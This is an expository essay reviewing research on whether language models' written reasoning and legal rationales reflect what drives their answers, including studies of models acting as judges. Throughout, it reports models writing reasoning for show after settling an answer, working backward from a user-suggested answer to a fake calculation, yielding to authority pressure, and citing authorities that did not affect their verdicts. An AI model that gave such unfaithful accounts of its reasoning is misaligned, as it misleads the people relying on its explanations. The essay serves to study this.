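Findings from small models answering short questions may not apply to large models that write for pages. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, they compared a probe's prediction, the answer the model gave when forced, and the guess of a second model that could read only the text so far. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can, the text doesn't show how far along the reasoning model is. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

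Boppana and colleagues used two multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which mostly asks for recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which asks graduate-level science questions that take several steps. On MMLU, the probe of the model's internal state predicted its answer well from the start, and the reader of its written reasoning caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, both started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the two rates of improvement, so a figure near zero means the probe and the reader improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning on hard questions may still have been partly for show.

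When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, its internal confidence in one option was over 90 percent from the beginning. It still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, it first favored an answer that fit an older version of the language. At step 38 it considered the version in the question and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

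Apparent doubt was fairly informative about whether the model's answer was already settled. In 215 of 522 MMLU runs, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent from start to finish. Steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization were less than half as common in those runs as in the others (2.0 against 4.5 per hundred steps). But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link in timing between a particular expression of doubt and a change in the probe's prediction, so any given "wait" may not reflect real doubt.

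The easy questions resemble Cardozo's easy cases, where it matters little whether the reasons come first. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do well without it. Those findings agree with the results on hard questions.

But even if a model needs to write something before it answers, it may not need the particular reasons it writes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of meaningless dots worked in place of readable reasoning. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text without hurting performance on a formal reasoning task.

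### The sentence that settles it

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. They cut the reasoning at every sentence to find the one after which the model's confidence jumped most, and called that point the commitment boundary. The change was usually abrupt. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and the answer hardly changed afterwards. Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, depending on the test, while gpt-oss-20b reached it after 43 to 68 percent.

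To test whether the boundary mattered, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, compared with 95 percent when they changed a fifth of those after it. The later text was full of hedging and rechecking, but most of it had no effect on the answer.

This looks surprisingly like the full procedure Hutcheson described, in which the judge searches for a while, suddenly reaches a result, and then writes a good deal without changing it. The model was really searching before the boundary, since it often held one or more other answers with some confidence and then dropped them. The pattern looks much less like the popular version of Hutcheson's account, in which the judge knows the result from the start.

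However, Scalena and colleagues kept only runs in which reasoning had made a large difference to the answer. They excluded questions that a model could already answer correctly without reasoning, where Hutcheson's prediction is most likely to be true. Their figures therefore describe what happens when a model needs to reason, not how often it needs to. The filter may also explain why they found that the boundary's position depended mainly on the model family, while Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered a great deal.

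*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on seven sets of problems. At each step, the researchers checked whether the model's internal probability for the correct answer had passed 30 percent, and whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two checks matched on 61.9 percent of steps. The researchers classified 58.0 percent of the mismatches as steps where the model had already committed to an answer but kept writing. Cutting the reasoning at one of these steps gave better accuracy than cutting it at a random step.

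The 61.9 percent figure is a share of steps, so it doesn't mean that models settled 38.1 percent of their answers early. It is also an average of results that varied widely. For example, Llama 3.1 8B matched on 91 percent of steps in one set of logic problems, while Qwen2.5-32B matched on only 4 percent in a set of planning problems.

Li and colleagues also found that the match tended to be worst where reasoning improved accuracy most, though much of this pattern comes from the planning problems. This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, who found that reasoning was most honest on hard questions. Both findings could be right if a model depends heavily on its first few steps to reach an answer, then keeps writing long after it has reached one.

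Early commitment also accounts for only some of models' errors. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about pictures. In 33.8 percent of them, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning, and in the rest it did so later.

### Working backward from a supplied answer

None of these methods shows how a model builds a reason to fit an answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic came closer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, produced which parts of its text, and compared three cases in which it had to do a multi-step calculation.

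In the first, the arithmetic was easy, and the model actually performed the steps it wrote down. In the second, it needed the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't compute. It wrote down a value anyway, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation behind it. In the third, the model had to multiply another difficult cosine by five, but the user had mentioned getting 4 as the answer. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The trace showed that it had in effect divided the user's 4 by five to find a cosine that would give that answer.

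The model's written calculation runs forward from 0.8 to 4. Radin's judges presented their premises in much the same way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls the model's behavior a form of motivated reasoning. This is the clearest case of rationalization in a model, since the researchers could see both the order in which the model worked and the cause.

This example is narrow, though. The user supplied the answer, whereas Hutcheson's came from the judge's own sense of the case. Anyone can also check a cosine with a calculator, which isn't possible for a finding that a judge works backward to, such as "the bus driver was a credible witness".

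### Reasoning first or deciding first

Moral dilemmas are closer to contested cases, because they have no agreed answer. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built 640 of them for *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025). In each, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two people or groups to save. They varied the size of the groups and who was in them, such as doctors, criminals, athletes or old people. They told each model either to reason and then decide, or to decide and then give its reasons.

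Models favored saving the larger group more when they reasoned before deciding. On a scale from 0 (always saving the single person) to 1 (always saving the larger group), they averaged 0.641 when they decided first and 0.792 when they reasoned first. If models always settled their answers before reasoning, asking for the reasoning first should not have made this difference.

The reasons changed as well. Samway and colleagues sorted them into consequentialist reasons, which appeal to results such as the number of lives saved, and deontological reasons, which appeal to duties or rules such as treating everyone equally. About 62 percent of the reasons models gave after deciding were consequentialist, compared with about 53 percent of those they gave before, even though the models that decided first saved fewer people.

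The explanation Samway and colleagues suggest is that a model that has to answer at once may rely on associations from its training, such as the higher standing of doctors, and save one doctor over five criminals. Asked why, it then writes about the doctor's future contribution to society. They didn't test this directly, but reasons given before the decision predicted the choices better than reasons given after it. The reasoning models in the study also saved larger groups more often than comparable ordinary models. This preference for saving more people may come from their training, so a high score doesn't mean that a model has found the right answer.

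This is roughly Liu's first experiment on Chinese judges with a model in the judge's place, and the order mattered in both. Liu's second experiment left open whether the content of the reasoning helps or only the time it takes. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) helps answer that question. It tested models in situations where an incentive pulled them away from their own moral judgment. In the two models that gave in to the incentive, thinking about what was at stake moved the choice back toward that judgment, and did so more than an equally long task without the moral thinking.

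An outside influence can also change a model's answer by changing its reasoning. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) pressured models with the supposed opinion of an authority or a majority, then classified the cases in which their reasoning went wrong. On factual questions, the reasoning reached the right conclusion in about 35 percent of these cases, but the model gave the suggested answer anyway. On moral questions, this happened in only 16 percent, and in 81.6 percent the suggestion had influenced the reasoning itself. A reader can spot the first kind of failure because the answer contradicts the reasoning. The second is harder to spot, as it would be in a judge whose liking for Horvat affected how she read the briefs.

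### Leanings against sources

There is less evidence for the attitudinal prediction. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stick to a document they were given when it conflicted with what their training favored. In 65.1 percent of its reasoning chains, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and depart from its content without comment. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful to the source in 81.3 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet therefore followed its leanings over the supplied text most of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 did so much less often.

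It can be right to depart from a source that is false, just as a justice may have a legal reason for refusing to follow a bad precedent. A fairer test for legal purposes would be to swap one respectable authority for another and check whether the verdict changes to match.

Kasat (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gives another reason not to infer a model's leanings from what it writes. Across 13 models and six moral dilemmas, the responses overwhelmingly used the principled arguments that psychologists place at the top of the scale of moral development. This hardly varied with the model's size or the prompt. In some models, the stated principle didn't match the chosen action.

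### From known answers to contested cases

Most of the timing studies used questions with a known answer, and some of their measurements require one. Li and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct answer, which nobody can do for an eviction case on which good lawyers disagree. Researchers could still use forced answers and probes on a contested case, because these methods require only the model's final answer.

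The finding about hard questions is the most likely to mislead, because contested legal cases are hard for a different reason. A GPQA-Diamond question takes several steps, and a model can't have the answer until it has done them. In a contested eviction, the difficulty is that each side has good arguments, and a model could lean toward the tenant as soon as it has processed the file. This makes the eviction closer to the questions about social behavior, where Cox and colleagues could read the answer almost perfectly in advance. But even those questions were mostly not contested, since the models gave the expected answer more than 80 percent of the time with written reasoning.

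So a model that rules on a contested case probably has a leaning that can be detected before it starts writing. The results on moral dilemmas suggest that reasoning can still change the ruling, and the experiments with social pressure suggest that the reasoning may be biased. This is an inference from related kinds of questions, and probing a model on close legal cases before and during its reasoning could test it.

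Wasserstrom's position holds up in these experiments where a reader can check the premises. A reader can see without a probe that Messi doesn't play basketball and that a car wash requires a car. In a contested case, a reader can still catch a conclusion that doesn't follow, but arguments for opposite verdicts could both pass that check, as they could for the two magistrates.

The strongest commercial models may behave differently from these. Outside researchers can't read the activations of a closed model, so nearly all the probing has used open ones, and several studies from the autumn of 2026 still tested older or smaller models. Boppana and colleagues found that, within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the answer to an MMLU question was available earlier in larger models. If that trend continues, a stronger model would settle more questions before it starts to write, because more of them would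 be easy for it.

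## What language models do with the judges' cases

Probing a model requires access to its activations, but anyone who can send it a prompt can change one detail of a case and see whether the verdict changes. Posner and Saran did this with both of the cases that federal judges had decided under laboratory conditions, the war-crimes appeal and the car accident. (This Posner is Eric, a law professor at the University of Chicago, not the judge Richard Posner.)

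### The war-crimes appeal

For *Judge AI*, they used GPT-4o, OpenAI's most advanced model when they began the project. They gave it the appeal 100 times, 25 for each combination of defendant and precedent. It read the agreed facts, the briefs and the statute in full. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for it, so it worked from summaries that it had written itself. It then upheld or reversed the conviction and gave its reasons in a paragraph. The percentages in the study imply these counts of convictions upheld:

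| | Precedent favors conviction | Precedent favors acquittal |
|---|---|---|
| Horvat (likeable) | 25 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Vuković (not likeable) | 24 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

Changing the precedent changed the share of convictions GPT-4o upheld from 98 to 76 percent. Changing the defendant changed it by only 6 points. GPT-4o upheld Horvat's conviction slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In both respects, GPT-4o resembled the law students rather than the judges.

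GPT-4o didn't follow precedent very closely, though. When the precedent favored acquittal, it still upheld 38 of 50 convictions. Posner and Saran suspect a bias toward upholding convictions, perhaps because appeals courts usually uphold them. Neither precedent was binding, so departing from it wasn't necessarily a mistake.

The precedent appears in 99 percent of the rationales and the statute in 76 percent, and none includes any discussion of policy. None contradicts its verdict, whereas three of the judges' rationales did. Courts often cite a precedent to explain why it doesn't apply, so a mention doesn't prove reliance. Still, someone who read only the rationales would guess that the precedent settled nearly every case, when it may have changed as few as 22 verdicts in 100.

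Chance also played a part. When Posner and Saran later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 verdicts changed, although the overall pattern didn't. A rationale that cites the statute and the precedent can't explain why the same law led to the opposite verdict in another run.

### Told to decide as a realist

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They gave it a 1949 article by Lon Fuller about trapped cave explorers who kill and eat one of their party. Five fictional judges with different philosophies write opinions in the article on whether the survivors are guilty of murder. When Posner and Saran asked how those five would rule on Horvat if the precedent favored conviction, GPT-4o predicted two votes to uphold, two to reverse and one abstention. So it could predict that judges with different philosophies might reach different results.

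Posner and Saran next told GPT-4o to decide the same case itself, using each philosophy in turn. It upheld the conviction every time. As a formalist, it wrote the same sort of legalistic paragraph as before. As a realist, it wrote about holding people accountable when they enable war crimes from a distance, and about "the legal realities of international warfare". They conclude that GPT-4o treats a realist as someone who explains why the law is good while applying it.

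If a judge gave textual reasons one day and policy reasons the next, always for the same side, we would suspect that neither set mattered. But a sincere realist could easily vote to convict Horvat, because deterring generals from arming war criminals is as respectable a policy as any that would favor freeing him. Posner and Saran also ran this test only on the combination in which GPT-4o had upheld all 25 convictions. The instruction might have changed some verdicts in the runs where the precedent favored acquittal, since the model's verdicts already varied there.

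The mismatch between GPT-4o's decisions and its stated reasons was clearer with another prompt, which said that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is and instructed the model to do the same. How sympathetic the defendant was still made no significant difference to its decisions, and several rationales mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work only to dismiss it. The effect of precedent disappeared, but 89 percent of the rationales still cited it, as most of the judges' had.

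### Asked as a scholar

In another version of the experiment, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a legal scholar and asked whether the trial court had decided correctly, instead of asking for a ruling. Precedent had a stronger effect on its answers than in the original experiment. The defendant's identity also had a statistically significant effect, which no rationale mentioned.

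If the effect is real, GPT-4o, like the judges, was influenced by something the law treats as irrelevant and left it out of its reasons. The omission needn't have been concealment, because legal writing about the elements of a crime doesn't usually discuss whether the defendant is a decent person. A model that imitates such writing will leave the subject out, whatever influenced its answer.

The details are less certain than the main finding. Posner and Saran write that, with one prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic. The judges had been harder on the unsympathetic defendant, yet the study describes this prompt as bringing the model closer to the judges. Either the study misreports the direction of the model's effect, or the model resembled the judges only in being influenced by the defendant. Posner and Saran also call the effect slightly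 stronger than the judges' because its p-value was lower (0.012 against 0.025), but a p-value depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the effect. None of the other prompts they tried produced a sympathy effect, so this one could be due to chance.

The role could plausibly matter. *Principled Under Pressure* found that a model can call an action wrong as an observer and then take that action when it must act itself. A scholar assessing a conviction is closer to an observer than a judge is.

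### Newer models, same appeal

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with six other models, each at two settings for the randomness of its output. Precedent had the expected effect in all but one of the twelve versions. The exception was GPT-4.1, which at one setting tended to do the opposite of what the precedent suggested. The effect of sympathy was much less consistent. Llama 4 Scout was harder on the unlikeable defendant at both settings, and GPT-4.1 only at its other setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on the likeable defendant at one setting and showed no sympathy effect at the other. Gemini 3 Pro showed none at either.

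Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathy cues because its summaries left them out, while newer models could read everything. But by their own description, the details about remorse and reconciliation appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o had read word for word.

They also report that most models decided more like students than like judges. That is true, but Gemini 3 Pro also differed considerably from the students. Averaged over the four combinations, its rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by about 60 points and from the students' by 33. We would expect almost exactly those gaps from a model that always did what the precedent suggested. The students followed precedent much less consistently, and a careful lawyer might not always follow it either, since neither precedent was decisive.

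### The car accident

The accident case has a more definite answer, at least in theory. For *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the complete materials 200 times, 25 for each combination of court, accident location and sympathetic party. It chose the designated state's law every time. Telling it that it was taking part in an experiment made no difference. It also didn't seem to recognize the original study. When asked where the materials came from, it couldn't identify their source, and several times it confidently named the law professor Cass Sunstein.

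| | Followed the designated law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

None of the models favored the more sympathetic party. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where Parker and Rodgers both lived, so it followed South Dakota's standard in every run and Wyoming's rule in none. This consistency produced a score that looks like guessing.

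GPT-4o and the two Llama models sometimes avoided the cap on damages, as the judges had. GPT-4o's mistakes all came from one version of the problem, in which the court sat in South Dakota and both people had lived in Kansas, so the standard required Kansas law and the cap. GPT-4o chose Nebraska law 21 times. In 12 of those rationales it misapplied the test of where the parties lived, usually by pointing out that they no longer lived in the same state. That was true by the time of the trial, but the test depends on where they lived when the accident happened.

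A model that was careless about dates should also have made mistakes when both people had lived in Nebraska. It could have decided that they no longer shared a home state and applied the law of Kansas, where the accident happened. Several judges did that, but GPT-4o never ruled wrongly in that version. All its mistakes spared Parker the cap, which suggests that it had found a reason for a result it already favored. We can't be sure, because the experiment didn't include a version without the cap to test whether the mistakes would stop.

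Seven of GPT-4o's 21 rationales mentioned that Nebraska has no cap, the likely motive for the ruling. None of the 17 judges who made the same ruling in the same version mentioned it.

### Why would a model follow the law so closely?

Posner and Saran's favorite explanation is that models learn what they call the official story. Opinions, textbooks and civics lessons describe judges as people who apply rules, so a model trained on those texts decides cases that way. This explains why the rationales don't mention sympathy, but it explains the verdicts less well. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 come from the same company and presumably learned from much the same legal texts, yet one ignored Wyoming's rule in every run and the other always followed it. The official story should also have less influence when a model isn't playing a judge. That could explain the scholar result, but Posner and Saran also told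 GPT-4o to imagine being a subject in a social science experiment, and sympathy had no effect there.

Developers might instead have trained respect for rules into their models. When Posner and Saran asked for an unethical ruling, they got a lecture and then a ruling with disclaimers. Testing a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant could separate this explanation from the official story. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this for political opinions in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. Three models' opinions were near the political center before that training and close to those of strong Democrats after it. Posner and Saran tested only finished models, so their results can't show which stage of training produced the formalism.

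The remaining possibility is that the models are better judges. *Judge AI* rejects this, arguing that GPT-4o decided like a law student and that nobody thinks students are better judges than professionals. But a student could be much worse at running a courtroom and still be better at an hour-long written problem, which is what law schools train students to do. Posner and Saran's better objection is that formalists and realists disagree about whether a good judge would always apply the cap to a badly injured woman, and counting how often a model applied it can't settle that disagreement.

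Differences in how accurately the models read the case best explain the accident results. To get the case right, a model has to identify where the court sits, find that state's doctrine and apply it to the right facts. The newest models made no mistakes, but some of the older ones did. A model that reads more accurately will look more formalist on a problem like this, whether or not anyone has trained it to respect rules.

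### Did the reasons do the work?

GPT-5's perfect score is strong evidence that the law affected its verdicts. Moving the court from Wyoming to South Dakota and changing nothing else reversed its ruling every time. The model's rationales rely on the doctrine that made this difference, so in that respect they are accurate, and few judges could offer Frank evidence as good for their own.

But the paragraph that GPT-5 wrote may not have produced the ruling. The prompt asked for a decision and then a rationale, and GPT-5, a reasoning model, had already worked through the problem before it answered, so the paragraph is closer to a judicial opinion than to the deliberation behind one. In the war-crimes appeal, Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o for a verdict with no rationale and got much the same results, so writing a rationale wasn't what made its verdicts follow the precedent.

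The score also can't show which of the stated reasons mattered. In one rationale, GPT-5 cited two South Dakota decisions and a section of the leading restatement, and distinguished a Hawaii case. The experiment changed the governing doctrine as a whole, so GPT-5 might have ruled the same way without any one of those authorities. Eric Posner doubts that models can reliably explain their decisions. He said in an April 2026 lecture that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

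### Can a model's leanings predict its rulings?

Segal and Spaeth would measure a model's politics with one set of questions and use the score to predict its rulings in contested cases, ignoring its rationales. A study that does exactly this is hard to find, although several from 2025 and 2026 come close.

Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to answer policy surveys and to vote, as a Supreme Court justice would, on 1,749 cases from 2006 onward. On the surveys, every model leaned toward the Democrats, about as consistently as a strong partisan. On the cases, every model voted to the left of Chief Justice Roberts, so the general direction matched. The models' rankings on the two tests matched much less closely. For example, GLM 5 Turbo and Nemotron 3 120B were among the most liberal on the 2022 survey but among the closest to the center on the cases.

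The models' votes were also scattered. Aldahoul and colleagues scored votes as +1 or −1 and calculated how much they varied, with 0 meaning perfect consistency and 1 an even split. The median was 0.30 for justices and 0.99 for models. This means the typical justice voted with the majority of colleagues from the same party about 92 percent of the time, while the typical model divided its votes between the two parties' positions about 55 to 45. The comparison is a little unfair, because it measures justices' loyalty to their own side but models' switching between sides. Still, stable preferences should be a poor predictor of votes like these. Aldahoul and colleagues think the models often couldn't tell from a case description which side was the liberal one.

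*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a method similar to Segal and Cover's use of newspaper editorials. The researchers searched public collections of training text for documents about the issues in 32 Supreme Court cases, and had a model rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. The ratings correlated with the answers eight language models gave on the same cases, while public opinion surveys had no strong correlation with those answers. This is evidence that something measurable outside a model can predict its position. But the models were older and mostly small, and they gave opinions on the issues without seeing briefs or precedents that might have supported a different answer.

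A language model's stated values are weak predictors of its everyday moral choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values such as security, tradition and benevolence, then had them choose what to do in 3,000 situations that people had described on Reddit. The correlation between the values the models endorsed and the values their choices favored was only about 0.3, slightly lower than the 0.4 for human volunteers. Yet the ten models' patterns of choice were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 or more. The attitudinal model can predict Supreme Court votes because justices such as Marshall and Rehnquist wanted different things. If language models mostly favor the same values in practice, knowing which one is deciding won't help much in predicting the decision.

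Legal leanings might predict rulings better than political ones. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models judged cases under 56 written rules for AI behavior. Most tended to read the rules broadly, but the tendency varied from rule to rule, so a single score per model would miss much of the variation. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, found that models' answers to constitutional questions were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to counterarguments. If a model's cut-point shifts this easily, the model would be very hard to place on Segal and Spaeth's line.

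### Real cases

Another problem with using decided cases is that a model may remember the outcomes. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the facts and central question of 110 split Supreme Court decisions. Without any information about the justice, the models gave the Court's answer 91 percent of the time. Always choosing the more common answer would have matched the Court only 57 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to recall, so a model's "vote" in a famous case may reveal little about its leanings.

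They then described an unnamed justice's legal philosophy to the models, using fourteen scales such as text versus purpose, and asked how that justice would rule. Accuracy rose from 50 percent, which the design guaranteed, to about 62 percent. Most of the improvement remained when they left out the scale closest to ordinary politics. This gives some support to Gillman's view that justices' legal philosophies help explain their votes, though legal philosophy and politics are hard to separate. The same scales could be used to score the models' own philosophies and predict their rulings, but the study did not do this.

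Posner and Saran chose laboratory cases partly to keep models from answering from memory. They cite a forthcoming study of their own, *Artificial Appellate Courts*, which simulates appellate panels on real cases. Their published results are becoming dated. They first posted the GPT-4o findings in January 2025, never gave GPT-5 the war-crimes appeal, and tested no Claude model on either case. By October 2026, Zheng and colleagues were already using GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Models of that generation would probably match GPT-5's perfect score on the accident case. The war-crimes appeal would be a more useful test, since competent judges have defended both answers.

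## Does the authority a model cites carry its verdict?

GPT-5 followed the governing doctrine every time in the car accident case, but its verdicts may not have depended on any particular decision it cited. To find out, a researcher has to change only the authority the model cites and see whether the verdict changes. A strong precedent seems to have influenced some Chinese judges who never mentioned it, whereas the worry with language models is that they cite authorities that had no effect on their verdicts.

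### Swapping the authority

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran this test on seven open models, ranging from 8 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They told each model to reason step by step, name the statute, precedent or clause it relied on, and give a verdict. Then they presented the same facts with a different authority. They used four collections of legal problems, with 30 cases for each comparison:

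| Problems | What the model decides | What changes | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Did the state violate this article? | Article 8 (private life) becomes Article 3 (torture) | 31.0–58.6% |
| US Supreme Court | Does the case belong to this area of law? | Criminal procedure becomes economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Does the contract contain this obligation? | One obligation becomes another | 43.3–50.0% |
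| CaseHOLD | Which of five legal holdings fits the gap in this text? | The cited case becomes "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

The prompt told the models to name an authority, and they named the right one in 66.7 to 100 percent of their answers. The contrast with the last column is therefore less damning than it looks. Even a careful lawyer wouldn't change every verdict when the article changed. If a state respected both a prisoner's privacy and his physical safety, "no violation" is the right answer under both articles.

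The right answers to the two questions differed for 12 of the 30 confidentiality agreements, so a perfect reader would have changed its verdict 40 percent of the time. The models changed theirs slightly more often. Three of them changed 13 verdicts each, including 8 of the 12 that should have changed and 5 of the 18 that shouldn't have. The clause seems to have affected their verdicts, though they often applied it wrongly.

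CaseHOLD produced the lowest figures, but they are the weakest evidence that models ignore citations. The model reads an excerpt from a court decision that cites an earlier case, and picks the statement of what that case decided. Changing the earlier case's name doesn't change the right answer, and the rest of the excerpt still shows what the case was cited for. A good lawyer would have kept the same answer, as Qwen3-8B always did. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the citation may have been redundant rather than ignored.

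The human rights cases are stronger evidence. Sadhu and colleagues drew a second sample in which the court had found a violation of exactly one of the two articles, so a model that applied the articles correctly would change its verdict every time. They also measured how often verdicts changed when they merely reworded the question, and when they replaced the article with a placeholder that had no legal standing:

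| Model | Reworded question | Placeholder | Other article, main sample | Other article, right answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 43% | 33% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 52% | 31% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 46% | 59% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15% | 18% | 41% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17% | 10% | 37% | 43% |

In the last column, no model changed its verdict much more often than the half of the time expected from tossing a coin for each question. Ordinary mistakes don't easily explain this. Qwen3-8B was right in 89 percent of the main-sample cases it answered. If it had been that accurate on both questions, with unrelated errors, it would have changed about 80 percent of its verdicts, but it changed only 48 percent.

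Perhaps the models mostly respond to the facts, and a file full of mistreatment leads to "violation" whichever article the question mentions. Sadhu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model names the authority in an opening formula and then bases its decision largely on patterns in the facts. Hutcheson's judge also reached a result before choosing the legal category, but only after studying the authorities.

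The samples are too small to rank the models; the 33 percent for Qwen3-8B, for example, has a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way. The placeholder also makes the results harder to interpret, because it changed both Qwen models' verdicts more often than the real article did. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed 40 percent of its human rights verdicts, about the same share as the smaller models. A model trained for legal reasoning did no better overall, though Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from partial files. None of the seven models is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

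### When the verdict settled

Those rates come from the verdicts that the models wrote. Sadhu and colleagues also followed the verdict inside each model as it reasoned. At the end of every sentence they took the hidden state, meaning the model's activations at that point, and applied the step that normally turns them into the next word:

P = softmax(W · LN(h))

Here h is the hidden state, LN rescales it, W gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the Supreme Court problems and the confidentiality agreements, the researchers compared the probabilities of "YES" and "NO", even if the model was about to write something else. For CaseHOLD, they compared the probabilities of the numbers that label the five possible answers. "No violation" is too long to measure this way, so for the human rights cases they took the 200 most likely next words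 and counted how many pointed to each verdict, correcting for words that turn up often anyway.

A verdict counted only if its score was at least 1.5 times the runner-up's. If "YES" has a probability of 0.30 and "NO" has 0.25 after the fourth sentence, the model is still undecided. If "YES" has 0.60 and "NO" has 0.20 after the seventh, and "YES" keeps a large enough lead to the end, the verdict settled at the seventh sentence.

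No verdict settled before the model had named the authority. This is weak evidence about cause, because the models usually named the authority in their first sentence, as instructed, and the first measurement came at the end of that sentence.

Sadhu and colleagues also counted how often a model named the authority again after its verdict had settled. On the Supreme Court problems, Qwen3-14B did so every time but changed only 30 percent of its verdicts after the swap. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did so 10 percent of the time and changed 76.7 percent. A reader judging by repetition would have wrongly concluded that Qwen's verdicts depended more on the authority. A model can still use an authority without repeating its name, so the count may miss some of the authority's influence.

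### Why a verdict might survive the swap

A verdict that stays the same without its cited authority isn't necessarily a rationalization. Suppose a statute requires notice that a landlord never gave, and the lease separately forbids evictions in winter. A model rules for the tenant and cites only the statute. A researcher deletes the statute, and the model still rules for the tenant. At least three explanations fit:

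| Deleted from the file | Either ground is enough | Only the lease matters | Neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Statute | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Lease clause | Tenant | Landlord | Tenant |
| Both | Landlord | Landlord | Tenant |

Swapping the cited authority can't distinguish between the three explanations, because it reveals only the first two rows, which are the same under all three. Deleting the lease clause, and then both grounds, would distinguish between them. If either ground is enough, the model gave a sufficient reason and left out a second one, as judges often do. If only the lease matters, the verdict rests on sound law, but the model cited the wrong part of it. If neither matters, the researcher should look for what does by changing the facts, starting with how pleasant the tenant is.

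Each version would need many runs, because rewording a question changed 14 to 23 percent of the human rights verdicts. A model may still draw on a real statute from its training after someone deletes it from the prompt, so an invented statute would be safer. Sadhu and colleagues point to another test, activation patching, which they didn't run. A researcher would replace the model's internal representation of the authority partway through its reasoning and see whether the verdict changed with it.

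Frontier models also mention things that don't change their decisions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) raised a probability that bore on the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the increase in 92 to 97 percent of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30 percent of cases. That can be reasonable, because a person can notice that a risk has grown and still think it small enough to accept.

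### Cases that turn on one rule

Long before chatbots, researchers in AI and law built cases to isolate a single rule. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated a 1993 experiment by Bench-Capon about an imaginary benefit for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital. Applicants had to meet six conditions, including being of pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. They also had to be under 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse was an inpatient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse was an outpatient.

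Small neural networks trained on 2,400 invented applicants classified about 99 percent of new applicants correctly. When Steging and colleagues tested them on applicants who met every condition except possibly the one about age, accuracy fell to between 50 and 53 percent. It was 50 percent when only the distance condition was in doubt.

The networks had not needed those two rules because the rejected applicants in their training data failed 4.1 conditions on average, so knowing four of the six rules was enough to classify almost 99 percent of cases correctly. When Steging and colleagues trained the simplest network on rejected applicants who each failed exactly one condition, its accuracy on both tests rose to about 86 percent, and to above 97 percent with 50,000 examples.

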